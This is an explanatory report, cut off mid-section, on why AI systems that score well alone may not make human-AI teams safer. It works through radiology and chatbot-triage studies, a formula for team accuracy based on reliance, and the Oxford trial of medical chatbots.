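# Why AI systems that perform well alone may not make people perform more safely

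## Task scores and safety measures

People increasingly work with AI systems on tasks where a mistake can injure someone. Radiologists read scans with software that marks suspicious spots, and members of the public ask chatbots whether a symptom needs an ambulance. Developers usually test such a system by itself, on cases with known answers. A good result is much weaker evidence of how well people will perform with the system than of how well it performs alone. In a randomised Oxford study of medical chatbots, Bean, Payne, Parsons and colleagues (2026) found that people who consulted a chatbot judged medical scenarios no better than people who relied on their usual sources, though the chatbots did well alone.

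In *Position*, a 2026 paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues argue that testing an AI alone and testing it together with a person measure different things, and that researchers often treat the test of the AI alone as the only one worth running.

### A clinician, an AI and a thousand scans

Suppose a clinician reads chest scans for cancer, and an AI system marks suspicious spots on the same scans. *Standalone performance* is how well the AI does with no person involved. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates such software, and its *Computer-Assisted Detection Devices Applied to Radiology Images and Radiology Device Data* (2022) recommends that makers report how the device does "in the absence of any interaction with a clinician".

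*Team performance* is how well the clinician and the AI do the task together. A companion document, the FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), describes how to measure it. Typically, a group of clinicians reads a set of scans with and without the device's marks. If they read the same scans twice, the agency recommends at least four weeks between sessions so that they do not remember the cases. The agency wants this second kind of test because of what it calls a "complex relationship" between the device's output and the clinician. The result can depend on the timing, number and shape of the marks, and on whether the clinician knows which abnormalities the device is designed to detect.

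Here are some invented results for 1,000 scans, 50 of which show a cancer.

| | Correct overall | Cancers missed (of 50) | False alarms (of 950) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician alone | 89.0% | 10 | 100 |
| AI alone | 95.2% | 8 | 40 |
| Clinician with AI | 93.7% | 13 | 50 |

*Augmentation* means that the team does better than the person alone. The clinician meets this standard on overall accuracy, gaining almost five points from the AI. *Synergy* is a harder standard because the team has to beat both the person alone and the AI alone. The team here does not beat the AI alone, which scores 95.2%.

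These definitions follow *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which illustrates them with a real experiment. The experiment found augmentation without synergy in spotting fake hotel reviews, where people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 69%. The researchers who ran it found synergy when they used the same set-up for classifying pictures of birds, where people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%.

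*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) uses "synergy" to mean what this report calls augmentation, the change in performance compared with the person working alone. Its reported gains of 16 to 24 percentage points therefore don't contradict the many studies that find no synergy.

### What makes a measure safety-relevant

A measure is safety-relevant if it counts harm or conduct that prevents harm. Overall accuracy, speed and user satisfaction measure task performance. They matter and often correlate with safety, but each can improve while the number of people hurt stays the same or rises.

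Accuracy is the most misleading of the task scores because it is easily mistaken for safety. In the example above, a clinician who called all 1,000 scans clear would be right 95% of the time, more often than the real clinician with or without the AI, but would miss every cancer. When dangerous cases are rare, missing them barely lowers the average.

The same thing happens with chatbots. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (2026), Xiao, Liao and colleagues put 150 patient questions about breathing problems to three chatbots in July 2026. Physicians judged 81.3% of Gemini 3.5 Flash's answers clinically acceptable, but in 16% of the 50 emergency questions the model recommended care that was not urgent enough (under-triage). ChatGPT-5.5 did better on both measures (88.0% and 8%), and Grok 4.1 did worse (74.0% and 22%). The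 researchers deliberately made a third of the questions emergencies. If only one question in a hundred were an emergency, a 16% failure rate on emergencies would lower the overall score by just 0.16 percentage points.

Over-triage, such as sending a healthy person to a doctor, wastes time and money, but under-triage, such as telling someone with a failing airway to wait a day, can kill. For that reason, *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) treats missed emergencies as its main result and exact agreement with the reference answer as secondary. The chatbots missed 23 emergencies and gave a high confidence rating each time, so users could not have spotted these errors from the stated confidence.

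The rate at which chatbots miss emergencies is hard to measure. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, found that OpenAI's consumer health tool chose the right level of care in 93% of semi-urgent cases but only 48% of emergencies. The emergencies came from only two scenarios, an asthma attack and a complication of diabetes, and asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 misses. In a supplementary test of textbook emergencies such as stroke, the tool missed none. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) reports a test of the same cases on six other leading models in four formats. The high miss rate did not hold up across models, and much of it depended on how the models were asked to answer. The gap between semi-urgent cases and emergencies is a good reason to look at emergencies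 separately, but the 52% miss rate is a poor estimate of how often chatbots miss them.

Another approach is to weight errors by how badly they could hurt someone. *IatroBench* (2026), a test of what language models leave out of medical answers, scores each answer from 0 to 4 for missing information and from 0 to 3 for wrong information. It then multiplies the omission score by a weight for the stakes of the case, which is 4.0 for emergencies where minutes count and 1.0 for control cases where caution is the right answer. Different weights could reorder the results, but the benchmark's main findings held with and without weighting.

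Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, asked specialists to rate over 4,000 possible actions across 100 real types of consultation. Depending on the model, following the AI's advice directly carried potential for severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, which are hard for a reader to notice because an incomplete plan looks much like a complete one. Harm rates, like accuracy scores, need a comparison. The study also scored a plan of doing nothing, which had a rate of 37%, worse than every model.

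Other measures cover what the person does when the AI is wrong. Lee (2026), in *From Accuracy to Readiness*, proposes counting how often the final decision matched the AI's in the cases where the AI erred. Accuracy alone doesn't show this. A clinician who copied the AI on all 1,000 scans would score 95.2%, the highest score anyone in the table could achieve, but would catch none of the AI's 48 errors. Lee also counts near-misses and cases where a person had the right answer but dropped it after seeing the AI's. Questionnaires can't replace these counts, because people may report little trust in a system and still follow it when they are short of time.

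Finally, researchers can count the harm itself, or something close to it. The Swedish MASAI trial tested AI support in breast cancer screening. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that the AI-supported group had 29% more cancers detected and that radiologists had 44% less reading to do. Neither of these task results shows how many dangerous cancers were missed, so the trial also counted interval cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026) defines these as cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of the last one. HealthDay (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without, among almost 106,000 women. The trial was designed to show that AI support was no worse, and it did. Some headlines reported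 the difference as a 12% reduction, which is more than a test of "no worse" can establish. AI still clearly helped, since radiologists had far less reading to do and there was no sign of extra missed cancers.

### Three ways of working together

What the person has to get right depends on where the AI comes into the work.

The AI may advise before the clinician decides. In what the FDA calls concurrent reading, the AI's marks are available at any time while the clinician studies the scan. The result then depends on *reliance*, meaning how far the clinician's decision follows the AI's output, regardless of how much the clinician claims to trust it. *Over-reliance* is following the AI when it is wrong, and *under-reliance* is setting it aside when it is right. One source of over-reliance is automation bias, a tendency to favour an automated suggestion over contrary evidence. For a safe result,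 the clinician must avoid both errors in each case and also search the parts of the scan that the AI did not mark.

The AI may instead check a decision that the clinician has already made. The clinician reads the scan unaided, settles on a finding, and only then sees the AI's marks. This requires the clinician to read as carefully as if no check were coming, and to be willing to reopen the case when the AI disagrees. This order offers some protection, because if the rules allow a mark to add a finding but never to cancel one, the check cannot itself cause a missed cancer, though it can cause false alarms. The protection weakens once the clinician relies on the check and reads less carefully the first time.

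Or the AI may act while a person supervises. The FDA treats software separately if it declares some scans normal without a clinician reading them. Because nobody can catch a wrong all-clear on the day, the supervisor has to audit samples, follow up the cancers that surface later, and have the authority to stop the system. In a partly automated car, supervision is continuous. Kulveit and colleagues point out that drivers must take over when the system reaches its limits, which means noticing the limit in time to act. Wu and colleagues expect medicine to move towards supervision too, because clinicians cannot keep reviewing every output as the volume grows.

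Real arrangements can combine these. In MASAI, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, the AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. A person still looked at every image, but the AI's score determined which women got a second reader. For the other women, only one radiologist could catch a cancer whose risk the AI had underrated.

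### Three claims about disappointing teams

Reports that "AI did not help" can mean quite different things.

People working with an AI often do worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI beat people without it by 0.53 standard deviations on average. Only 171 of the comparisons also measured the AI alone, and in those the team scored 0.35 standard deviations below whichever did better, the person or the AI. Teams may be capable of more than this. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the 74 papers behind the group's similar earlier result and found that most of the experiments lacked features that help people learn when to follow an AI, such as telling them how their decisions turned out.

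A person working with an AI may perform worse than the AI alone but still more safely than they did without it. Wu and colleagues gave 101 US physicians cases to manage with and without AI. On a score that weights errors by severity, the physicians' plans were better with AI than without it, but worse than those of many AI systems alone, partly because the physicians left out good recommendations that the AI had given them. This result is a reason to improve how physicians use the tool rather than to take it away.

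A different claim is that there is no augmentation, meaning that the team does no better than the person alone. The Oxford chatbot result is of this type. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* also found that when people received an AI's advice without a conversation, teams gained nothing on the questions the AI got wrong. For a tool sold as an aid to judgement, this is a more serious failure than doing worse than the AI alone. It may not be a failure if the aim was to save labour. Screening that misses no more cancers with 44% less reading achieves that aim.

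The remaining claim, that the team is better on average but worse on safety, is the easiest to overlook. With the AI, the clinician in the table went from 89.0% to 93.7% correct because there were fifty fewer false alarms, but missed cancers rose from 10 to 13. Suppose the AI's marks helped the clinician find two cancers that an unaided reading would have missed, while the absence of a mark led the clinician to dismiss five that an unaided reading would have caught. Lee's framework separates the two from the five by recording the clinician's first decision, the AI's output, the final decision and the truth for every scan. The pooled figures in *AutoAnalysis* cannot separate them because they combine speed, accuracy and creative quality on one scale. Vaccaro and colleagues themselves warn that gains in these are not equivalent for practical decisions.

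Whether the clinician in the table should keep the AI depends on how much worse a missed cancer is than a false alarm. With the AI, the clinician misses three more cancers but raises fifty fewer false alarms, so the two options are equal if a missed cancer is about 17 times as bad as a false alarm. Anyone who thinks it is worse than that should prefer the clinician alone, at 89%.

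## Why the team's result cannot be read off the AI's accuracy

The clinician in the table missed more cancers with the AI's help than either of them missed alone. No one could predict this from the two standalone scores, because they don't show which cases each gets wrong or what the clinician does when the two disagree. Anyone who knows both can calculate the team's result with simple arithmetic.

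### Four kinds of case

If the person and the AI each judge every case before seeing the other's answer, the cases fall into four groups.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | p11 | p10 |
| Person wrong | p01 | p00 |

Each symbol is a share of all cases. The first digit is 1 if the person is correct and 0 if not, and the second digit is the same for the AI. The person's accuracy is therefore p11 + p10, and the AI's is p11 + p01.

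Now the person sees the AI's answers and makes the final decisions. Where both were right, the decision stays right. Where only the AI was right, the person adopts its answer in a share s of the cases. Where only the person was right, the person keeps that answer in a share k of the cases and gives it up in the rest. So:

team accuracy = p11 + s·p01 + k·p10

A low s means under-reliance and a low k means over-reliance. Both depend on the person's psychology as well as on the AI.

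The team beats the person alone when this total is larger than p11 + p10, which simplifies to:

s·p01 > (1 − k)·p10

In other words, the mistakes that the person corrects by following the AI must outnumber the right answers that the person gives up by following it. The team beats the AI alone when the total is larger than p11 + p01, which simplifies to:

k·p10 > (1 − s)·p01

Here the AI's mistakes that the person overrules must outnumber the AI's right answers that the person rejects.

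Suppose the person cannot tell the AI's good answers from its bad ones, and follows it in 75% of disagreements whoever is right. Then s is 0.75, k is 0.25, and team accuracy is three quarters of the AI's accuracy plus one quarter of the person's. This weighted average cannot exceed the larger of the two accuracies, so this person never achieves synergy. Combining the two conditions shows that synergy requires s + k to be above 1, which means the person has to follow the AI more often when it is right than when it is wrong. If s + k is below 1, the team can do worse than either the person or the AI alone, as it did on the clinician's cancers.

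The formula also gives the team's gain from a more accurate AI. Suppose developers raise the AI's accuracy by one percentage point and the person's habits do not change. If the improvement falls on cases the person gets wrong, the team gains s points. If it falls on cases the person gets right, the team gains only 1 − k points, because the only benefit is that the AI no longer misleads the person on those cases. For someone who always knows when to follow the AI (s and k both equal to 1), this second improvement adds nothing to the team's accuracy. The AI's standalone score rises by the same amount in both cases.

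This reasoning assumes that when the person and the AI agree on an answer, that answer becomes the final decision. The assumption is most plausible for yes-or-no decisions where the person settles on an answer before seeing the AI's. It is less plausible for a long conversation with a chatbot, which can lead to an answer that neither had at the start or raise doubts about an answer that both had right. The reasoning also fails if people look less carefully because they expect help, since the shares then no longer describe how they work.

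### More accurate overall, more dangerous cases missed

Another invented example has 1,000 cases, of which 100 are dangerous and 900 are routine. The person is right on 80% of the dangerous cases and 90% of the routine ones, and the AI is right on 70% and 98%, respectively. Within each group their errors are independent, so the AI is equally likely to be wrong whether the person is right or wrong. When they disagree, the person follows the AI 75% of the time.

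Because the AI's and the person's errors are independent, each share can be found by multiplying probabilities. For example, both are right on 80% × 70% = 56% of the dangerous cases. The fractions below are averages over many such batches.

| | Both right | Only the person right | Only the AI right | Neither right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous (100) | 56 | 24 | 14 | 6 |
| Routine (900) | 793.8 | 16.2 | 88.2 | 1.8 |

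The team catches the 56 dangerous cases that both the person and the AI catch, 10.5 of the 14 that only the AI catches, and 6 of the 24 that only the person catches. It therefore catches 72.5 and misses 27.5, whereas the person alone misses 20. The team gets 864 routine cases right (793.8 + 66.15 + 4.05), compared with 810 for the person alone.

Overall accuracy rises from 89.0% to 93.65%, close to the AI's 95.2%. The team raises 54 fewer false alarms but misses 7.5 more dangers.

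The next table varies s and k to find out what would repair this.

| | s | k | Dangerous cases missed | False alarms | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 0 | 1 | 20 | 90 | 89.0% |
| AI alone | 1 | 0 | 30 | 18 | 95.2% |
| Team as described | 0.75 | 0.25 | 27.5 | 36 | 93.65% |
| Follows the AI less | 0.25 | 0.75 | 22.5 | 72 | 90.6% |
| Accepts every right answer from the AI | 1 | 0.25 | 24 | 14 | 96.2% |
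| Keeps more of their own right answers | 0.75 | 0.75 | 15.5 | 28 | 95.7% |
| AI may raise an alarm but not cancel one | varies | varies | 9.5 | 102 | 88.8% |

If the person follows the AI less often in all cases, the team's results only move back towards the person's own. If the person accepts every right answer from the AI, the team scores 96.2%, which beats both the person and the AI, so it has achieved synergy on accuracy. But it still misses four more dangerous cases than the person does alone.

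The real fix is a higher k on the dangerous cases. With s at 0.75, the AI helps the person catch 10.5 dangerous cases they would have missed alone, so k has to exceed about 0.56 for the losses to be smaller than that gain. If k is also 0.75, the team misses 15.5 dangerous cases, and the person is clearly safer with the AI than alone.

A rule can reduce missed dangers without improving the person's judgement. In the table's last row, a case that the person calls dangerous stays classed as dangerous whatever the AI answers. If only the AI raises the alarm, the person follows it 75% of the time, as before. Missed dangers fall to 9.5 and overall accuracy to 88.8%, both the lowest in the table, so a hospital that chose by accuracy would reject the option that misses the fewest dangers. Accuracy falls because the person can no longer use the AI to clear false alarms.

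### How a less accurate AI can be the better partner

If s and k matter this much, an AI that helps people choose when to follow it may be more useful than one with a higher score. One way an AI can help people choose is by making errors they can predict.

Suppose a different AI is right on only 60% of the 100 dangerous cases, but all its errors occur on a type of case that the person can recognise, such as blurred scans. The person ignores the AI on those cases and follows it on the rest. If the AI's errors are independent of the person's, the team misses only the 8 cases that both get wrong. With the 70% AI, whose errors the person could not predict, the team missed 27.5.

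In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) tested whether people can learn an AI's *error boundary*, the line between the cases it gets right and those it gets wrong. Workers recruited online played a game in which objects passed along an assembly line and an AI called Marvin judged whether each was defective. A worker could accept Marvin's answer or press a button that computed the correct one. Accepting a right answer earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, and using the button earned nothing. Accepting therefore made money on average only if Marvin was right more than 80% of the time.

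Workers had to discover from experience where Marvin failed. For one worker, Marvin was wrong about every small circle. The worker first learned to distrust small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones, and after about 45 rounds worked out that colour did not matter.

Bansal and colleagues conclude that AI systems with the same accuracy can produce different team results. Teams earned more when one simple description, such as red squares, covered all of the AI's errors than when it took two, such as red squares and small circles. They earned less when the objects had more features to keep track of. Inconsistent errors were harder still. Workers improved with practice when the AI erred on most objects of one type and never on others, but when it erred on 85% of that type and 15% of everything else, the share of workers making the best choice stayed near half.

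The game made learning easier than most jobs do, because workers found out immediately whether each decision was right. The researchers also dropped the lowest-scoring quarter of workers as likely spam. The game left out the workers' own skill, since the button always produced the right answer. Other evidence is limited. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026), a human-factors paper, notes that little earlier research compared different patterns of AI error.

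Software updates can make an AI's errors less predictable to its users. Bansal and colleagues cite their earlier experiment, in which an update to a more accurate AI could make the team worse because the new version made errors on cases where users had learned to trust the old one. In the formula, the update raised the AI's accuracy and lowered k.

#### Training an AI for the team

Developers could also train an AI for the team's result directly. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, worked out how this would go for a person who either accepts the AI's answer or solves the case alone. A right decision is worth 1, a wrong one costs β, and solving the case costs λ in time and effort. The person solves cases correctly with probability a. If the AI reports confidence c, and the person takes it at face value, accepting is worth c − (1 − c)β and solving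 is worth a − (1 − a)β − λ. The person should therefore accept only when:

c ≥ a − λ/(1 + β)

For a person who never errs, with β at 1 and λ at 0.5, the threshold is 0.75. When the AI's confidence is below that, the person ignores it and its accuracy makes no difference to the team, so it makes sense to give up accuracy on those cases in exchange for more answers that are both confident and right. If mistakes are penalized five times as heavily (β = 5), the threshold rises to about 0.92, so higher stakes narrow the range of cases in which the AI can save effort.

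On an artificial dataset, this training lowered a simple model's accuracy from 85.8% to 69.3% but raised the team's average payoff from 0.593 to 0.654. So the most accurate AI does not always produce the best team result, even when the user is perfectly rational.

The results on real data were much weaker. Bansal and colleagues used records on German loans, US credit risk, reoffending and deaths in hospital. The expected payoff, calculated from the model's own confidence, usually improved, but the actual payoff, based on whether decisions were right or wrong, fell on all four datasets with both types of model they tried. The study had no human participants, and they warn that accepting confident answers without further thought can be dangerous in real settings. The paper establishes the principle but does not provide a working method for building a better teammate.

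#### Confidence that separates right from wrong

An AI's confidence can help a person even when its errors have no pattern that the person could learn. Whether it helps depends on *metacognitive sensitivity*, which is how reliably an agent gives higher confidence to its right answers than to its wrong ones. One measure of it is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer carries more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 means the confidence is useless for telling right answers from wrong ones, and 1 means it separates them perfectly.

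Sensitivity differs from calibration, which measures whether answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. An AI that is right on 80% of cases and always reports 80% confidence has perfect calibration but no sensitivity, because its confidence is the same whether it is right or wrong. Developers can often correct poor calibration afterwards by rescaling the confidence numbers, but poor sensitivity is hard to correct without changing the model.

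Sensitivity, or how well an AI's confidence distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones, can matter more to the team's result than the AI's accuracy. Suppose a person is right on 80% of cases of every kind. One AI is right on 85% and equally confident every time, so the best the person can do is always follow it and score 85%. Another AI is right on only 75%, but it is confident on half the cases, where it is right 98% of the time, and unsure on the other half, where it is right 52% of the time. If the person follows it when it is confident and relies on their own judgment otherwise, the team scores 89%.

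Li and Steyvers, in *The Importance of Metacognitive Sensitivity in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2025), call this an inversion and derive the conditions under which it occurs. When the person does little better than guessing, the combined accuracy depends almost entirely on the AI's accuracy. As the person's own accuracy rises, the AI's sensitivity matters more. They tested the theory on nearly 29,000 human judgements of distorted photographs, paired with the answers of 20 versions of five image classifiers. For each image, a statistical rule chose whichever answer was more likely to be right. Higher sensitivity in either partner went with higher combined accuracy, and the predicted results had a correlation of 0.92 with the observed ones.

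In that test, no person saw an AI's confidence and decided how to use it. The result shows how much a good rule can gain from two sets of confidence ratings, and people may gain less. Confidence ratings can also be unreliable in the cases where safety depends on them. In the psychiatric triage test, no rule for weighing confidence would have caught the missed emergencies.

#### Errors that do not overlap

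An AI can correct a person only on cases that the person gets wrong and the AI gets right. If the AI in the worked example missed all 20 dangerous cases that the person misses, plus 10 others, it would still be right on 70%, but it could not prevent any of the person's misses. If its 30 errors were all on cases the person catches, the two together could in principle catch all 100.

*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (Radpour, 2026) argues that an imperfect AI can still improve safety when it works alongside a person. The paper responds to a benchmark of laboratory safety whose makers judged current models unsafe to deploy, partly because none scored above 70% at identifying hazards. If the person spots 80% of hazards and the AI 70%, and their errors are independent, only 20% × 30% = 6% of hazards get past both. Under the same assumption, the AI would raise detection from 50% to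 85% for a tired person who spots half the hazards. There is good reason to expect their errors to differ, since a language model does not get tired or stop noticing a risk after months of routine work.

The worked example uses the same accuracies, but the team there missed 27.5% of dangerous cases. Radpour's 6% is the best case, because it assumes that the person acts on every hazard the AI finds and never drops a correct concern because the AI did not flag it (s and k are both 1 in the formula). Radpour acknowledges that the gain depends on whether people act on the AI's warnings, and that errors become correlated when people defer to it uncritically. The argument is still a sound objection to a fixed pass mark for the AI alone, and it is strongest for an AI that can only add warnings.

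An AI that errs on different cases from the person helps only if the person can tell, at least some of the time, which of the two is right. If the person follows the AI in 75% of disagreements regardless of who is right, the team misses 27.5 dangerous cases whether the errors overlap completely, partly or not at all, because the result is a weighted average of the two accuracies and overlap changes neither. If the person instead sides with whichever is right in 75% of disagreements (s and k both at 0.75), the team misses 22.5 dangerous cases with complete overlap, 15.5 with independent errors and 12.5 with no overlap.

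### What the pooled experiments found

Experiments with real people fit this picture fairly well. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pools 370 results from 106 experiments reported in 74 papers. Every experiment measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. The paper gives the pooled results in standard deviations (Hedges' g) because the studies used different scales.

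| Comparison | Pooled difference (g) |
|---|---|
| Team against the person alone | +0.64 |
| Team against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 |
| The same, where the person was better alone | +0.46 |

On average, people working with AI did better than people working alone, but no better than whichever of the two was stronger alone. This gain was 0.64 standard deviations, enough to move an average person to about the 74th percentile of people working unaided if scores follow a bell curve. The results depended heavily on whether the person or the AI was better alone. The combination outperformed both when the person was better, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

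The earlier examples of hotel reviews and bird pictures, from *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023), show both patterns. With an AI that was right 73% of the time, people's accuracy rose from 55% to 69% on reviews and from 81% to 90% on birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust their own answer over the AI's.

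The formula offers a less psychological explanation for part of the difference. If the person's errors and the AI's are independent, and people have the same modest skill on both tasks (s and k both at 0.65), the team would score about 71% on hotel reviews, just below the AI, and about 82% on birds, just above the person. The gap between the partners was 18 points on reviews and only 8 on birds. A larger gap is harder to overcome because the weaker partner has fewer chances to correct a mistake and more chances to turn a right answer into a wrong one.

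That doesn't account for the whole bird result. To reach 90%, under the same assumption, people had to settle correctly about 86% of the disagreements in which either they or the AI was right. On hotel reviews, people could have reached 69% by following the AI in 78% of disagreements without being able to tell when it was right, or by following it less often with some ability to tell. The averages fit both explanations, and only a record of each decision could distinguish them.

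Cabrera and colleagues designed the experiment to improve that judgement. The instructions described the AI as 90% accurate, but a third of the items came from types on which it did much worse. Some participants also saw a short note on those items giving the AI's accuracy for that type. Each task and condition had only 25 people, who judged 30 items each, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The notes could raise team accuracy by raising both k and s: people corrected more of the AI's failures and followed it more on items without a note, where it was more reliable. The benefit depended on whether people could already see the failures and whether they knew the right answer once warned. The notes made no significant difference to how far people said they trusted the AI.

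#### How far to trust the averages

The pooled figures average over very different results, so they are a poor guide to how a particular product will perform in a particular hospital or court. Vaccaro and colleagues found that 97.7% of the variation in the synergy results reflected real differences between studies rather than chance (a statistic called I²). The experiments also date from January 2020 to June 2023, so most used older kinds of AI. In more than 95% of the human–AI systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

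The augmentation figure is probably too high, because statistical tests suggested that studies in which the team beat the person were more likely to be published. The tests showed no such problem for synergy, but that comparison is slightly biased against the team, because the partner that scores higher in a small experiment tends to have been helped by chance.

For safety, the experiments' greatest weakness is that many measured only overall accuracy, which in the worked example went up even as dangerous misses did. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that in radiology or bail decisions a rare error can be extremely harmful, so it may be worth keeping a person who prevents such errors even if the AI is more accurate on average. The minus 0.54 is therefore not enough to decide whether to remove the person.

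#### Feedback and the division of work

Teams may also have done worse because people had little chance to learn during these experiments. According to *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, the typical experiment was a single session of about 30 decisions without practice, and only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions in which people were told which decisions had been right. Synergy averaged +0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it, though neither figure was clearly different from zero.

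The contrast was sharper where the AI explained its answers. Synergy was +0.30 when people received explanations and feedback, and −0.31 when they received explanations without feedback. Only the negative figure was clearly different from zero, and the positive one rests on just 24 results. Plausibly, an explanation makes an answer more persuasive whether or not it is right, and people learn to discount wrong answers only if they find out which ones were wrong. However, no study in the set assigned feedback at random, so studies with feedback may have differed in other ways.

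Even if feedback works as well as this suggests, it can't come quickly in many safety-critical jobs. A radiologist may wait up to two years to learn that a scan contained a cancer, and may never find out if the patient moves away. According to the same reanalysis, delayed or noisy feedback makes learning harder.

The *AutoAnalysis* results on generative AI, which came from an almost entirely different set of studies, also showed augmentation without synergy. Vaccaro and colleagues found that teams beat the person alone by a wide margin when the AI was stronger alone, but not when the person was stronger. We would expect this from the formula, because people can correct more of their own mistakes by following a stronger AI.

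*AutoAnalysis* also found better results when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. This avoids the problem of s and k, because nobody has to choose between two answers to the same question. Only 3 of the 106 earlier experiments had divided the task in advance, too few to show a clear effect. The newer evidence is stronger but still exploratory. AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction, and the researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage.

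### Doctors with language models

So far, language models have improved doctors' diagnostic accuracy only slightly on average. *The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy* (Tretow, Schwebel and colleagues, 2025) pooled 15 studies with 498 physicians and found that help from a language model improved accuracy by 0.20 standard deviations. According to Yesil Science's *AI helps doctors make slightly better diagnoses* (2026), the team's updated analysis covers 42 studies up to June 2026 and found a gain of 0.22 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.18 to 0.27. If accuracy follows a bell curve, that gain moves an average doctor to about the 59th percentile of unaided doctors.

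The estimate hardly changed when the number of studies nearly tripled, so a small average benefit looks fairly secure. However, the evidence comes mostly from simulated cases, and many of the studies are preprints. The analysis compares doctors with and without AI help, so it shows augmentation but doesn't test for synergy, where doctors with AI outperform both doctors alone and AI alone. It also pools diagnostic accuracy, which counts a missed heart attack and a missed cold as equal errors.

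The average hides large differences between tasks. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* reports that 42 orthopaedic physicians diagnosed 40 cases, then reviewed them again with suggestions from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Accuracy rose from 42% to 69% among mid-career physicians and from 59% to 83% among senior ones. Some of the gain may come from seeing the cases twice. But a large gain is also most plausible for rare diseases, because doctors seldom see them and a model may have learned about them in training. This corresponds to a large p01 in the formula.

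The format of the AI's advice also affects the team's accuracy. In a radiology experiment, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, doctors who saw a model's standard answer scored 5 percentage points higher than doctors without AI, and those who saw a list of possible diagnoses scored 2.5 points higher. Neither difference from doctors without AI was statistically clear, but the format of the advice had a large effect on accuracy. A benchmark of the model alone would not measure that effect, because it arises only when a doctor reads the advice and decides what to do with it.

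## What people tell the AI and what they take from its answers

The formula for team accuracy treats the AI's accuracy as fixed. That is reasonable when the AI and the clinician look at the same scan, but a chatbot has only what its user types. If someone asks about a headache and leaves out that it began suddenly, the chatbot responds to a less alarming case. Its reply may then list several possibilities, and the user has to pick the right one. The benefit of an accurate AI can be lost at either step, even if the user neither over-relies nor under-relies on it.

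### The Oxford trial

The most detailed evidence comes from the Oxford trial of medical chatbots. Bean, Payne and colleagues, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), recruited 1,298 UK adults and asked them to imagine having a set of symptoms at home. Each person worked through up to two of ten scenarios, which ranged from a common cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a life-threatening bleed around the brain. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions that led them to choose it.

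Three doctors revised the scenarios until they agreed on the right course of action for each. Four other doctors, who had not seen those answers, listed the conditions each scenario might suggest. An answer about conditions counted as correct if it included at least one from their combined list.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group, which could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service site. heise's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?* gives the percentages. The researchers also tested the models alone by giving them the full scenarios.

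| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| Average of the models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People with a chatbot | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| Control group | 47% | about 43% |

People with a chatbot were no better than the control group at choosing a course of action, and they were worse at naming a relevant condition. They were also less likely to name a serious condition the doctors had marked as a red flag. All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent their case was. Even so, people who had used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to say they would recommend language models to friends and family for medical purposes.

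The models alone identified the right conditions about 60 percentage points more often than people using them did, but they chose the right course of action only about 13 points more often. Even when given every fact, the models were not very good at choosing the right level of care, so they were part of the problem in the decision that matters most to safety.

The 60-point gap probably overstates how much people failed to learn from the chatbots. An answer counted as correct if it included one correct condition, with no penalty for wrong ones. This scoring favoured long lists, but participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. The comparison with the control group is fairer because both groups were people answering the same question.

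### Where the right answers disappeared

Bean and colleagues searched the conversations and found that the chatbot had mentioned a relevant condition in 65.7% of those with GPT-4o, 67.0% with Llama 3 and 73.2% with Command R+. On average, about 26 of the 60 points were lost before the chatbot named a relevant condition, and the other 34 or more between its reply and the user's final answer.

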